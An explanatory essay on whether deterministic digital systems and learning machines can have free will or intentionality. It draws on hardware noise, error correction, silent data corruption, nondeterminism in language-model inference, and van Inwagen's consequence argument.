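# Free will and intentionality in deterministic information systems, and what learning changes

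## The question and the argument in outline

Free will is the kind of control over one's actions that people have in mind when they say a choice was up to somebody. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about whether anyone could have it in a world where the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. Digital computers raise a narrower question, because engineers build them so that the same internal state and input always give the same output, even if nature itself is full of chance. Some people conclude that a computer has no free will, whatever physicists discover about the world. They add that learning makes no difference, since a machine that learns changes itself by a fixed rule.

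A separate question that often comes up alongside this one is whether anything stored in such a machine can be about something, the way a memory of Paris is about Paris. Philosophers call this property intentionality, and it has less to do with free will than the word suggests.

### The argument in numbered steps

A few terms make the argument easier to state. The *state* of a system is everything stored in it that, together with the input, settles what it does next. A system is *system-deterministic* if its present state and input fix its next state and its output. The *parameters* of a learning system are the stored numbers that learning changes, such as the weights of a neural network, and the *update rule* is the procedure by which the system changes them. The argument then runs:

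1. Digital systems are system-deterministic, whether or not the world as a whole is deterministic.
2. A system whose state and input fix its output has no free will.
3. Learning changes a system's parameters, but only by an update rule that itself stays fixed.
4. So learning systems have no free will either.

For an ordinary program, premises 1 and 2 are enough. Premise 2 also covers a system that learns from experience, if the parameters are part of the state and the update rule is part of what determines the next state. Premise 3 is included to answer the objection that premise 2 doesn't apply to such a system because it seems to go beyond what its makers put into it.

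Premises 1 and 3 concern how computers work. The next section covers whether premise 1 holds for actual hardware, and the section on the fixed rule of learning systems covers whether premise 3 is true. Premise 2 is philosophical, and most of the dispute is about it. The section on the argument from a fixed program covers what supports premise 2, and the three after it cover possible ways to avoid it: choice at the level of an agent's goals, unpredictability, and randomness. Someone might also accept that all three premises hold at the moment a system acts, but still think that training can make the system's actions its own. A separate section, after the one on learning, covers that possibility.

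### A machine as two functions

System determinism has an exact form that needs only two functions:

next state = f(state, input)

output = g(state, input)

A function has exactly one value for each combination of arguments, and the definition contains no more determinism than that.

A vending machine that sells one kind of drink for two coins has two states, depending on whether it already holds a coin. A customer can insert a coin or press the refund button.

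| State | Input | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coin held | Coin | One coin held | Nothing |
| One coin held | Coin | No coin held | Drink |
| No coin held | Refund button | No coin held | Nothing |
| One coin held | Refund button | No coin held | Coin returned |

The first coin produces nothing and the second, identical coin produces a drink. The machine is deterministic, but its output differs because its state changed between the two coins. In a deterministic machine, the same input *in the same state* gives the same output. "Same input, same output" is therefore a bad summary of how computers behave, because it fails for any machine with a memory.

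If the machine starts in state s₀ and receives inputs x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, its state is f(s₀, x₀) after one step and f(f(s₀, x₀), x₁) after two. Each further step applies f again. The starting state and the inputs so far therefore determine the output at every step, however much the state has changed.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described digital computers in much this way and called them discrete-state machines. His example is a wheel that clicks round by 120 degrees every second unless an outside lever stops it, with a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. One table gives the next position from the last position and the lever. Another gives the lamp from the position alone, which is a special case of g. The computer then working at Manchester had, by his figure, about 2 to the power of 165,000 states where the wheel has three. Nobody could write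 out such a table, but the description has the same form. (The paper ends with machines that learn, a case for the section on learning.)

Turing also granted that "strictly speaking there are no such machines", because everything really moves continuously. A light switch, for example, passes through positions between on and off, which people ignore because doing so does no harm. The two functions are therefore part of a description of the machine. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, argues more generally that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that whether a model is deterministic depends on how its inputs and behaviour are defined. For example, a description of the vending machine that omits the held coin cannot explain why inserting a coin sometimes produces a drink and sometimes produces nothing. Premise 1 therefore makes two claims, that every digital system has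 a deterministic model of the right sort and that the hardware's behaviour continues to match that model.

### Determinism in the world and in the machine

*World determinism* is the much larger thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything later. If it is true, every human action can be traced back to the laws and the state of the world in the distant past (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Compatibilism*, 2004). World determinism differs from fatalism because deterministic laws could govern a world in which no god or destiny had ordained any event (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Determinism*).

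The exact definition of determinism is in dispute. *Deterministic Theories* (2025) considers two possible worlds that are identical at all times before now. Whether they breach determinism depends on whether they also agree now, which can depend on difficult questions about what it takes for two worlds to agree. Scientists nevertheless seem confident when they sort theories into deterministic and chancy ones. Lee goes further. Following a principle he credits to Hermann Kopetz of the Technical University of Vienna, he holds that it makes no sense to ask whether the physical world is deterministic. One can still ask whether the best theory of the world is deterministic, and that is enough for the contrast with machines.

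A machine can be system-deterministic even if world determinism is false. Adrian Wyard's *Summary*, from his series of short web essays on human, robotic and divine agency, gives a useful example, though he uses it to discuss how God might act in the world. A Geiger counter near a radioactive source clicks at intervals that quantum physics leaves open, and a computer translates the length of each interval into a letter of the alphabet. If the decays are chance events, nothing in the distant past fixes which letters appear. But the computer adds no chance of its own, because given its starting state and the intervals, one sequence of letters has probability 1 and every other sequence has probability 0. If anything, the computer removes some variety, since many slightly different intervals yield the same letter.

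Premise 1 holds "whatever physics says" in the sense that the machine turns inputs into outputs by a fixed rule, even if chance affects the inputs and, through them, the outputs.

Turing also noticed that a discrete-state machine is easier to predict than the world. His tables reminded him of Laplace's idea that the position and velocity of every particle at one moment would be enough to predict the whole future. But in the universe at large, small errors grow. Moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. The states of a discrete-state machine are so far apart that such errors do not build up, so fairly accurate knowledge of its present state gives fairly accurate knowledge of its state many steps later. This difference concerns only prediction, since a system can be deterministic even if no one can predict it.

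The distinction also shows that the argument depends on assumptions about people. If world determinism is true, a person's complete physical state and everything acting on it from outside fix what that person does next, so premise 2 rules out free will for people as well as computers. The argument distinguishes computers from people only if nature is indeterministic and people, unlike chips, make some use of that indeterminism in choosing. In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, Blum and Blum (2022) avoid this complication by assuming that both the entity and its world are deterministic. They hold that such an entity cannot have free will as people usually understand it, though it can rightly believe that it does. The argument here reaches the same conclusion without assuming a deterministic world, so it needs a different defence.

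### What free will might require

Most philosophers' positions on free will fall under three names. *Compatibilists* hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. The Stoic Chrysippus already believed that causes determine every human choice, but that an action is still up to you when it results from your own choice rather than outside compulsion. Hobbes and Hume defended versions of compatibilism in the modern period. *Incompatibilists* hold that free will requires indeterminism, and those who also think that some agents have free will are called *libertarians* (unrelated to the political movement). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), many scholars regard Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, as the first clear libertarian. *Sceptics* think that nobody has free will.

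For *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), Bourget and Chalmers surveyed academic philosophers about these views in late 2020. Of the 7,685 people they invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

| Answer on free will | Share who accept it or lean toward it |
|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.2% |
| Libertarianism | 18.8% |
| No free will | 11.2% |
| Other | 11.4% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. Fewer than a quarter of the invited philosophers took part, so the respondents may differ from the rest, as Bourget and Chalmers note. Still, compatibilism has a large lead, which matters for premise 2. A compatibilist can accept everything that engineers claim about computers and see no reason in those claims to deny that computers have free will. But the survey question was about free will in general and did not mention machines,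 and a compatibilist may still think that a computer lacks free will for some other reason, for instance that it wants nothing.

Much of the disagreement is about two conditions that free will might have to meet. One is *alternative possibilities*, which requires that the agent be able to take any of two or more courses of action. On this view, a voter choosing freely between two candidates must be able to vote for either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a short argument that determinism rules out free will of this kind: someone who acts of her own free will could have done otherwise; if determinism is true, nobody can do otherwise; so if determinism is true, nobody acts of her own free will.

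The other condition is *sourcehood*, which requires the agent to be the origin of the action and not merely a channel for outside causes. A person picks up a cup of coffee, for example, but her heartbeat just happens in her. *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will* gives the example of driving to work, which on this conception I choose freely only if my choice does not ultimately derive from anything outside me. The argument is that free action requires the agent to be its ultimate source, that under determinism sufficient conditions for every action existed long before the agent was born, and that determinism therefore rules out free action. This argument does not depend on whether the agent has alternatives, because even an agent who had them would not be free if her choice ultimately came from elsewhere.

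Compatibilists have disputed nearly every point in these arguments. Some deny that free will requires the ability to do otherwise, some deny that determinism removes that ability, and some deny that control requires being an ultimate source. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they rarely claim that a determined agent could be the ultimate source of what she does.

In both arguments, "determinism" means world determinism, with causes that reach back to the remote past. Neither argument, as it stands, establishes premise 2 for a computer in an indeterministic world, where the remote past may not fix the computer's inputs. Defenders of premise 2 have to replace the distant past and the laws of nature with the machine's state and input, then show that the reasoning still works.

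Wyard's argument in *Digital Computers will Always be Machines* rests on sourcehood. He discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Robotic Agency*, also by Wyard, holds that Deep Blue is no more an agent than an ordinary PC. Since such computers are digital, he argues, they are fully deterministic, and "there is no behavior they can exhibit that is not reliably traceable" to an external source, which may be the programmer, a stimulus from the environment, or both. He regards the future of the universe as open for all practical purposes, so his argument does not depend on the universe being deterministic.

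This account of where the behaviour comes from is right, since the nested functions contain a starting state that somebody put there and a list of inputs that came from outside. The claim that traceability excludes agency needs more argument, because on a deterministic view one could trace a person's behaviour to outside causes too. In *Machines and Beings*, Wyard answers that we find agency where causal chains disappear, for practical purposes, inside objects too complex for our instruments to follow, above all the human brain. But the chains may still be there, and Wyard himself admits that the search for agency may stop at minds only as long as we don't know how their parts work. He doubts that more knowledge would eliminate human agency, but he gives no independent reason why it could not.

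### Intentionality and intending

Intentionality is the property of being about something, and intending is one of many states that have it. If someone intends to ring her sister tonight, she has settled on doing something, and her intention is about ringing her sister. Her belief that her sister is at home and her fear that her sister is ill also have intentionality, but neither is an intention to do anything. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses "intentional" in this wide sense. He counts as intentional states both beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent how things are to be.

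Determinism concerns how one state follows another, whereas whether a state is about anything depends on its relation to something else, which the functions f and g do not specify. The vending machine's table labels one state "one coin held", but an engineer could rename the two states A and B without changing the machine's behaviour. We therefore cannot tell from the table whether the state is about a coin or whether only the people who read the label take it that way. Adding chance would not settle the question either, because the Geiger counter's letters are no more about anything than the vending machine's drinks are, even though the letters are undetermined.

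The two questions are connected in one way, because List makes acting on beliefs and desires the first of his three conditions for free will. If that is correct, a computer whose states were about nothing would lack free will even if compatibilism were true, and even if its circuits ran on quantum noise. But having real beliefs, about the weather for example, would not be enough to show that a computer had free will, because premise 2 would still need an answer.

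## How digital hardware keeps physical chance out of its outputs

According to Premise 1, a digital system's state and input determine what it does next, even if nature is indeterministic. But heat jostles the electrons in a chip's wires, cosmic rays pass through the chip, and no two transistors are exactly alike. If the premise is true, it is because engineers have kept these physical effects from changing the stored bits.

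### Thresholds, gates and the clock

A digital circuit represents 0 and 1 as voltages. On a chip with a 0.7-volt supply, a wire near 0 volts represents 0 and a wire near 0.7 volts represents 1. The simplest gate is the inverter, or NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Its two transistors act as complementary switches, so a low input connects the output to the supply and a high input connects it to ground. An idealised inverter switches at a threshold of 0.35 volts, so inputs of 0.05 volts and 0.2 volts both give an output of 0.7 volts.

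The output voltage comes from the power supply, not from the input, so a small error in the input disappears at the gate. Engineers call this signal restoration, and it matters because computations run through very long sequences of gates. If every step added an independent random error of 2 millivolts and nothing removed it, the total error would grow with the square root of the number of steps. After a million steps it would be about 2 volts, nearly three times the whole signal. With restoration, an error gets through only if a disturbance at one gate pushes a voltage across the threshold. Small errors therefore do not build up in a discrete-state machine, as Turing noticed.

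Voltages still pass through intermediate values whenever they change, and gates differ slightly in how fast they switch. The circuits that store bits, called flip-flops, copy their inputs only at the ticks of a clock, a signal that rises and falls at a steady rate, billions of times a second in a modern processor. Designers make the interval between ticks longer than the slowest chain of gates needs to settle, so whether a gate took 9 or 11 picoseconds has no effect on the stored bit. The "state" in the function f is the content of the flip-flops and the memory at a tick, and it excludes whatever happens between ticks.

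Signals from outside, such as key presses, can change just as a tick occurs and leave a flip-flop with a voltage between 0 and 1. Designers pass these signals through two or more flip-flops in a row to give the voltage time to settle. Physical noise may still affect when the input arrives, by changing whether a key press registers at one tick or the next.

### The size of thermal noise

Heat makes the voltage at any point in a circuit fluctuate around its average. For a point, or node, with capacitance C, the standard deviation of the fluctuation is √(kT/C), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. *Thermal noise driven computing* uses this formula to work out what computing with very weak signals would cost in energy. For a node of 1 femtofarad at room temperature (300 kelvin), it gives:

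kT = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 = 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules

kT/C = 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ ÷ 10⁻¹⁵ = 4.14 × 10⁻⁶ volts squared

√(kT/C) ≈ 0.002 volts, or 2 millivolts

A threshold halfway up a 0.7-volt signal leaves a margin of 350 millivolts, or about 170 standard deviations of the noise. If the noise is Gaussian, the probability that the voltage is on the wrong side of the threshold at a given moment is less than 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰. A chip with a hundred billion such nodes, each with a trillion chances to fail every second, would have had only about 4 × 10⁴⁰ chances to fail if it had been running since the Big Bang. Engineers can manage with a much smaller margin. *Noise-based logic* (2008) gives 12 times the noise as a safe margin for microprocessors, with an error probability of around 10⁻²⁵.

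Some nodes have a capacitance below 1 femtofarad. *Dissipation-Reliability Tradeoff for Stochastic CMOS Bits in Series* (Murphy, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) gives about 0.05 femtofarads as the low end for modern transistors. At that capacitance, the noise is about 9 millivolts and the margin is about 38 standard deviations, so the Gaussian probability of noise exceeding the margin is still below 1 in 10 to the power of 300.

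These exponents are only rough estimates, however. *Large deviations theory for noisy non-linear electronics* (2022) points out that transistor noise at low voltages comes from individual electrons crossing the device, and that the Gaussian approximation fails for rare fluctuations, the only kind that matters here. Murphy and colleagues modelled the electron hops one by one and found that the typical time before a bit flips grows exponentially with the square of the supply voltage, as it does in the Gaussian estimate. Their calculations cover supplies of roughly 28 to 36 millivolts, because flips become too rare to compute much above that range. Ordinary logic runs at 0.7 to 1 volt, so the exact rate there is an extrapolation, but on any of these models it is far too small to observe.

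This reliability requires extra energy. According to *Thermal noise driven computing*, microprocessors at the time used far more than 25,000 kT of energy per bit, when about 70 kT would have been enough for low-error operation. Part of the surplus protects against other disturbances, since *Noise Limited Computational Speed* lists power supply fluctuations and interference from the surroundings alongside thermal noise. Engineers have also given up speed. *Computation using Noise-based Logic* (2010) cites a 2002 forecast that thermal noise would end the growth of clock speeds within six to eight years. Growth stalled a year after the forecast, partly because of leakage currents, and the paper describes limited clock speed as a choice that keeps bit errors down.

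### Error-correcting memory

A memory cell may have to hold a bit for hours. A single particle of radiation can flip that bit from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, by releasing enough electric charge in the wrong part of the cell. *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) notes that such flips are rare in any one device but inevitable across a large number of them.

Thresholds do not help once a bit has flipped, because the wrong value is as stable as the right one. Error-correcting memory therefore stores extra bits. A small version protects four data bits, A, B, C and D, with three check bits. The hardware sets the first check bit so that it and A, B and D together contain an even number of 1s. The second does the same for A, C and D, and the third for B, C and D. If A later flips, the two checks that include A fail and the third passes. No other single flip produces that pattern,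 so the circuit can identify A as the wrong bit and flip it back.

*Trikarenos* (2024) describes a test of this kind of protection on a processor in a neutron beam. The beam caused 18,786 single-bit errors in about 2.5 million bits of memory, and the hardware detected and corrected all of them.

Two flips in the same group can make the small code fail. If A and B both flip, the check on A, B and D passes and the other two fail, which is the pattern for an error in C. The circuit would then flip C as well, leaving three wrong bits. Practical codes usually add another check bit to at least detect double errors, but one particle can upset several neighbouring cells at once, which *A 55-nm SRAM Chip* mentions as a threat to error correction.

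### Particle strikes and faulty cores

Some errors get past all of these protections. After analyzing a recent incident with an A320-family aircraft, Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. It asked airlines to install software or hardware protection immediately. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 6,000 jets might need the fix.

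In data centres, defective chips are a bigger problem than radiation. Some manufacturing defects escape factory tests and occasionally make a processor give wrong results without any error message, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the kind of bit flips that radiation causes. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate a similar rate for Google's fleet, about 1,000 chips per million, with a range from 318 to 1,857 across eleven hardware platforms. They regard these numbers as a lower bound because their tests cannot catch every defect.

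Even a chip known to be defective gives correct outputs most of the time. The median defective processor in their tests gave 820,000 incorrect outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 50 days. The figure was 916,000 for the defective chips that Google used to train machine-learning models.

These defects seem at first to break system determinism, because a defective chip can carry out the same instruction twice, on the same numbers and within the same program, and get two different results. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) used this behavior to test more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspected or known to be defective. They ran programs that computed the result of each checked instruction a second time, and the tests exposed defects on 100 servers.

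But the difference need not involve chance. Vavelidou and colleagues simulated a processor with one control signal forced to stay on, and had it multiply the same two numbers twice in a row. The first multiplication went ahead before one of the numbers had arrived from memory, so it used a leftover zero instead. By the second, the number had arrived, and the result was correct. The simulation was deterministic. The results differed because the processor's internal state had changed between the two multiplications, just as the vending machine's state changes between two coins.

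A real chip's behavior also depends on voltage and temperature, which are not counted as part of its stored state. Mitra and colleagues say this is why a defective chip may fail a test on one run and pass it on the next. A physicist who knew every voltage on the chip might find a rule that fits all the results, if physics allows one. But premise 1 depends on the engineer's model, which contains only bits and does not fit those results.

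Healthy hardware does behave deterministically, at least in the most direct test among these studies. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, compared 15 healthy machines from a cloud provider with 15 that had failed its tests. They fixed the order of all instructions so that ordinary rounding could not cause differences. Every healthy machine then gave the same result for the same computation. Twelve of the 15 faulty machines gave some wrong values in an experiment on parts of a language model. On the worst machine, nearly 3% of the values were wrong in one type of calculation, while on another, errors were extremely rare.

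Rare errors add up in large training runs. Ma and colleagues cite six unplanned interruptions from silent corruption during 54 days of training for Meta's Llama 3, and a Google estimate of one event every week or two for Gemini. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) concludes that the usual protections (spare voltage and time, error-correcting codes, and running a computation more than once) reduce silent errors without eliminating them.

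### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Users of language models see a much more common kind of variation, even when no hardware is faulty. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The temperature setting controls how readily the software picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, so identical requests should give identical answers, but in practice they often don't.

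The explanation begins with rounding. Computers store most fractions approximately, with a limited number of digits, and round again after each addition. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the order of the additions can change the result:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Each of these lines gives the same result every time it runs. But if a program adds the numbers in one order on one run and in another order on the next, it will give two different answers. Language models add up long lists of numbers for every token, usually with fewer digits than in this example.

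Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, argues that parallel hardware does not cause the changes in the order when a language model answers a request. Many engineers had blamed it because a graphics chip performs thousands of operations at once, and tiny differences in timing could affect which one finishes first. But if a graphics chip multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times, all the results agree to the last bit.

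The order of the additions depends instead on how busy the server is. The server processes requests in batches, which are larger when more people are using it. A large batch has enough work for each core of the chip to add whole sums from start to finish. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines their partial results, which changes the order. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people send requests at the same time.

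To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. From the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

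A difference in the last digit of a sum usually has no effect, because one token is much more probable than the others. But when two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the software picks. That token then becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer, so the two texts can become very different. The number 80 comes from one model and one prompt, so it is weak evidence of how much other answers vary.

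The lab repaired the software by rewriting the relevant parts to add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the server was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on the first repaired version and 42 seconds after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same repair into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

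Even before the repair, the server was deterministic if we count everyone's requests and the way the software grouped them as its input. It looked nondeterministic to each user because she knew only her own prompt. So the 80 answers are not a counterexample to premise 1, although they show how easily someone can overlook part of the input and mistake the result for chance.

### Drawing a word with a seed

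Most chat services do not run at temperature zero. They let the model's probabilities guide a draw, which sounds like chance but usually involves none. Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The soup was" and gives three words these probabilities:

| Word | Probability | Range of draws that select it |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.6 | 0 up to 0.6 |
| cold | 0.3 | 0.6 up to 0.9 |
| green | 0.1 | 0.9 up to 1 |

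The software gets the number it needs, between 0 and 1, from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that computes random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. A toy generator could multiply the current number by 21, add 9, and keep the last two digits. With the seed 3, it calculates 3 × 21 + 9 = 72, so the draw is 0.72 and the word is "cold". The next two numbers are 21 and 50, which give draws of 0.21 and 0.50. Anyone who starts again from 3 gets the same draws and, if the probabilities are also the same, the same words.

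Real generators work with much larger numbers and produce sequences that pass demanding statistical tests, but they are just as repeatable. The generator's current number is part of the system's state. If a service gives different answers to the same prompt, it usually started from different seeds. A replay also requires the same probabilities, which the rounding differences from the previous example could change. These differences would rarely change the selected word, because a draw of 0.72 still selects "cold" if the boundary moves from 0.6 to 0.6001.

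### Chips that let noise in

A hardware random-number generator is meant to be unpredictable. It amplifies a small physical fluctuation, such as thermal noise, and turns it into bits. Many processors contain one, mainly because secret keys must be hard to guess, and software often uses its bits as seeds for a pseudorandom generator. Pineda (2020), in *Entropy, Computing and Rationality*, argues that a computation that uses these bits is still deterministic. On his account, the number from the environment is a hidden argument of the function, and the function still gives one value for each combination of arguments. Wyard's computer with the Geiger counter has the same structure, since all the chance is in the input.

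*Probabilistic bits*, or p-bits, are harder to describe in this way. An ordinary bit is held in place by an energy barrier so high that noise never carries it across. In a p-bit, engineers lower the barrier until noise flips the bit back and forth, and they use inputs to make one value more likely than the other. They do this to get random samples from physical noise instead of computing them. Murphy and colleagues, one of whom works at the chip company Extropic, mention magnetic, optical and superconducting versions, as well as ones made from standard transistors. *Taming non-equilibrium thermal fluctuations in subthreshold CMOS circuits* (2026) gives a formula for how the voltages in such low-power circuits change. The formula maps the present voltages to a probability distribution over the next ones, whereas an ordinary chip maps its present state to a single next state.

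Premise 1 can distinguish computers from people only if "input" means what the machine's interface takes in. Under that definition, a computer that reads random bits from a separate device is system-deterministic, but a p-bit chip is not, because its noise is internal. If that noise counted as a hidden input, as Pineda counts random numbers from outside, state and input would fix the chip's output, but the same would then be true of almost anything, including a coin toss or a brain.

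Neither kind of chip shows that nature is indeterministic. Thermal noise is random in the sense that nobody can predict it, but if world determinism is true, its causes still determine it.

### Noise in the brain

The argument's contrast between computers and people depends on the brain, which certainly contains noise. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. These depend on ion channels, tiny protein pores in the cell membrane that let charged atoms through. Recordings from single channels show the current switching on and off at irregular moments, because heat shakes the protein between its open and closed shapes.

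How much this matters depends on the number of channels. If a patch of membrane has 10,000 channels and each is open half the time, independently of the others, about 5,000 are open at any moment, with a standard deviation of 50, or 1%. With 100 channels, the standard deviation is 5 out of 50, or 10%. Thin nerve fibres and small patches of membrane are therefore noisier than large cell bodies. These margins are narrow compared with the 170 standard deviations in the transistor example, and a few channels may determine whether a neuron close to its firing threshold fires.

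Neuroscientists have also found that when an animal sees the same picture many times, a neuron in its visual cortex fires a different number of spikes each time, and the variance of that number is often about as large as its average. But when researchers repeatedly inject the same fluctuating current into a neuron in a slice of brain tissue, the neuron fires at nearly the same moments each time. Much of the variation in the living animal may therefore come from other neurons whose activity the experimenter did not control, rather than from chance. The Feynman answers varied for a similar reason, because each user saw only one of the inputs.

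Researchers dispute whether noise in ion channels ever affects a decision. The noise may average out, because decisions involve very many neurons, or it may grow, because each neuron influences thousands of others and an extra spike can alter the activity that follows. Such growth would matter most when two options are almost equally attractive. No experiment has traced a person's choice back to the random opening of a channel, and it is hard to see how one could with present methods.

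Entropy measures how unpredictable a signal is, but it does not distinguish chance from complicated causes. The toy generator runs through all 100 two-digit numbers before it repeats, so a count of how often each number appears gives the highest possible entropy, even though a single rule fixes the whole sequence. Pineda thinks that the brain is an "entropic machine" and refers to neuroscientists' measurements of its entropy, but those measurements do not by themselves show whether the brain's signals come from chance.

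The evidence therefore supports part of the contrast between brains and chips. Chips have wide margins against noise and restore their signals at every gate, while neurons work much closer to the level of their noise. There is no comparable evidence that people use that noise to make choices. The section on randomness covers whether doing so would make them freer.

### How far the premise holds

Premise 1 is true of digital systems as engineers normally design them, provided that the input includes everything that reaches the machine, such as other users' requests, the timing of signals and any random bits from outside. It isn't true of every chip at every moment, because particle strikes and defects can cause errors, or of chips that deliberately use p-bits.

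The exceptions give little support to the claim that computers have free will, because anyone who relied on them would have to hold that a computer becomes free when it malfunctions. Engineers treat a different result on an exact replay as a fault and look for the cause. Ma and colleagues describe a cloud provider that runs a small training job on each new machine and rejects the machine if its results differ from the expected ones. Determinism is in this sense part of what it means for a digital computer to work properly.

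## The argument from a fixed program to no free will

Premise 2 is that a system whose state and input fix its output has no free will. The usual reason is that such a system chose neither its program nor its inputs, and once it had them, it could not have done anything else. Philosophers have developed a detailed parallel argument about people. The best-known version is the *consequence argument*, which Peter van Inwagen presented in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). It needs only small changes to apply to a machine.

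### Van Inwagen's consequence argument

Nobody has any say in what happened in the distant past or in what the laws of nature are. Van Inwagen concludes that if these determine everything people do, nobody has any say in their own actions.

To make this exact, he used an operator, N. "N(p)" means that p is true and that nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. The operator follows two rules:

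- Alpha: if p is necessarily true, then N(p).
- Beta: if N(p), and N(if p then q), then N(q).

Alpha covers truths such as 2 + 2 = 4. Beta, the transfer rule, passes the lack of choice from one truth to another. For example, nobody has a choice about whether the Sun will one day swell up, or about whether the oceans will boil if it does. By Beta, nobody has a choice about whether the oceans will boil.

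Now let H be the complete state of the world at some moment before there were people, L all the laws of nature, and A the fact that Anna raises her hand at noon. The argument runs:

1. Necessarily, if H and L, then A. (World determinism)
2. Necessarily, if H, then (if L, then A). (The same claim, rearranged)
3. N(if H, then (if L, then A)). (From 2, by Alpha)
4. N(H). (Nobody has a choice about the distant past)
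5. N(if L, then A). (From 3 and 4, by Beta)
6. N(L). (Nobody has a choice about the laws)
7. N(A). (From 5 and 6, by Beta)

Any other truth could replace A, so if the argument works, determinism leaves nobody with a choice about anything. The conclusion that nobody has free will also depends on the assumption that free will requires a choice between alternative possibilities.

### The machine version

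For a machine, let N(p) mean that p is true and that the machine itself has never had any choice about whether p is true. R is the fact that the machine works according to the functions f and g, S is its starting state, X is the list of inputs it has received so far, and O is its latest output.

1. Necessarily, if R, S and X, then O.
2. N(R).
3. N(S).
4. N(X).
5. Therefore N(O).

Applying Alpha puts an N in front of the first line, and applying Beta three times gives the conclusion. The first line follows from the definition of a function and doesn't depend on the laws of nature or the distant past, so the argument can apply even in an indeterministic world. For example, the computer that turns Geiger counter clicks into letters may receive inputs that nothing in the past determined, but it has no choice about when the atoms decay.

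N(X) needs more defence than the other premises, because many machines influence their own inputs. For example, when a hospital delivery robot turns left, its camera records whatever is on the left. A defender of the argument can answer by going through the inputs one at a time. The first arrives before the robot has done anything, so the robot had no choice about it. Together with R and S, that input fixes the first output. The second input depends on the first output and on how the surroundings respond to it, and the robot had no choice about either. The same reasoning applies to every later input.

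The argument also covers states that the machine produced itself. Suppose that at nine o'clock the robot's camera shows boxes in corridor A, so the robot stores a plan to use corridor B, and at ten it turns into corridor B. The robot's own plan, which no programmer installed, may well be the best explanation of the turn. But f produced that plan from what was in memory and what the camera showed. If the robot had no choice about those, it had no choice about the plan, and so none about the turn. The same reasoning applies to whatever was already in memory, back to the starting state.

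### A coin that nobody tosses

In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson published a counterexample to Beta. A coin stayed in a drawer all day, although Anna could have tossed it. It didn't land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, since nobody could have made sure that it did. For the same reason, nobody had a choice about its not landing tails. But Anna did have a choice about whether both were true, because if she had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads or tails.

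Alpha and Beta together lead to a false conclusion about the two facts, p and q. "If p, then (if q, then p and q)" is a truth of logic, so by Alpha nobody has a choice about it. Applying Beta once with N(p) and again with N(q) gives N(p and q), which is false. Since Alpha is hard to doubt, Beta must be wrong.

Van Inwagen accepted this in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000) and changed the meaning of N. N(p) now requires, roughly, that nobody was able to do anything such that, if they had done it, p might have been false. Anna was able to toss the coin, and if she had, it might have landed heads. So N(p) is false, and the counterexample fails. Beta is valid in this sense, because if p and "if p then q" both stay true whatever people do within their abilities, then q does too.

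The machine version still works after the change, but it needs stronger premises. Suppose a program can trigger a device that tosses a coin and reports the result as the next input. The program's inability to control how the coin lands is no longer enough to establish N(X). The program must also have been unable to do anything except what it did, whether that was triggering the device or leaving it alone. The step-by-step reasoning about inputs is meant to show this.

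Compatibilists can still reject the premises. David Lewis argued in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981) that a person in a deterministic world may be able to do something even though some law would have been broken if she did it, and that this doesn't require the power to break laws herself. Compatibilists can similarly reply that the robot was able to take corridor A, although its memory, its inputs or the working of its hardware would have been different if it had.

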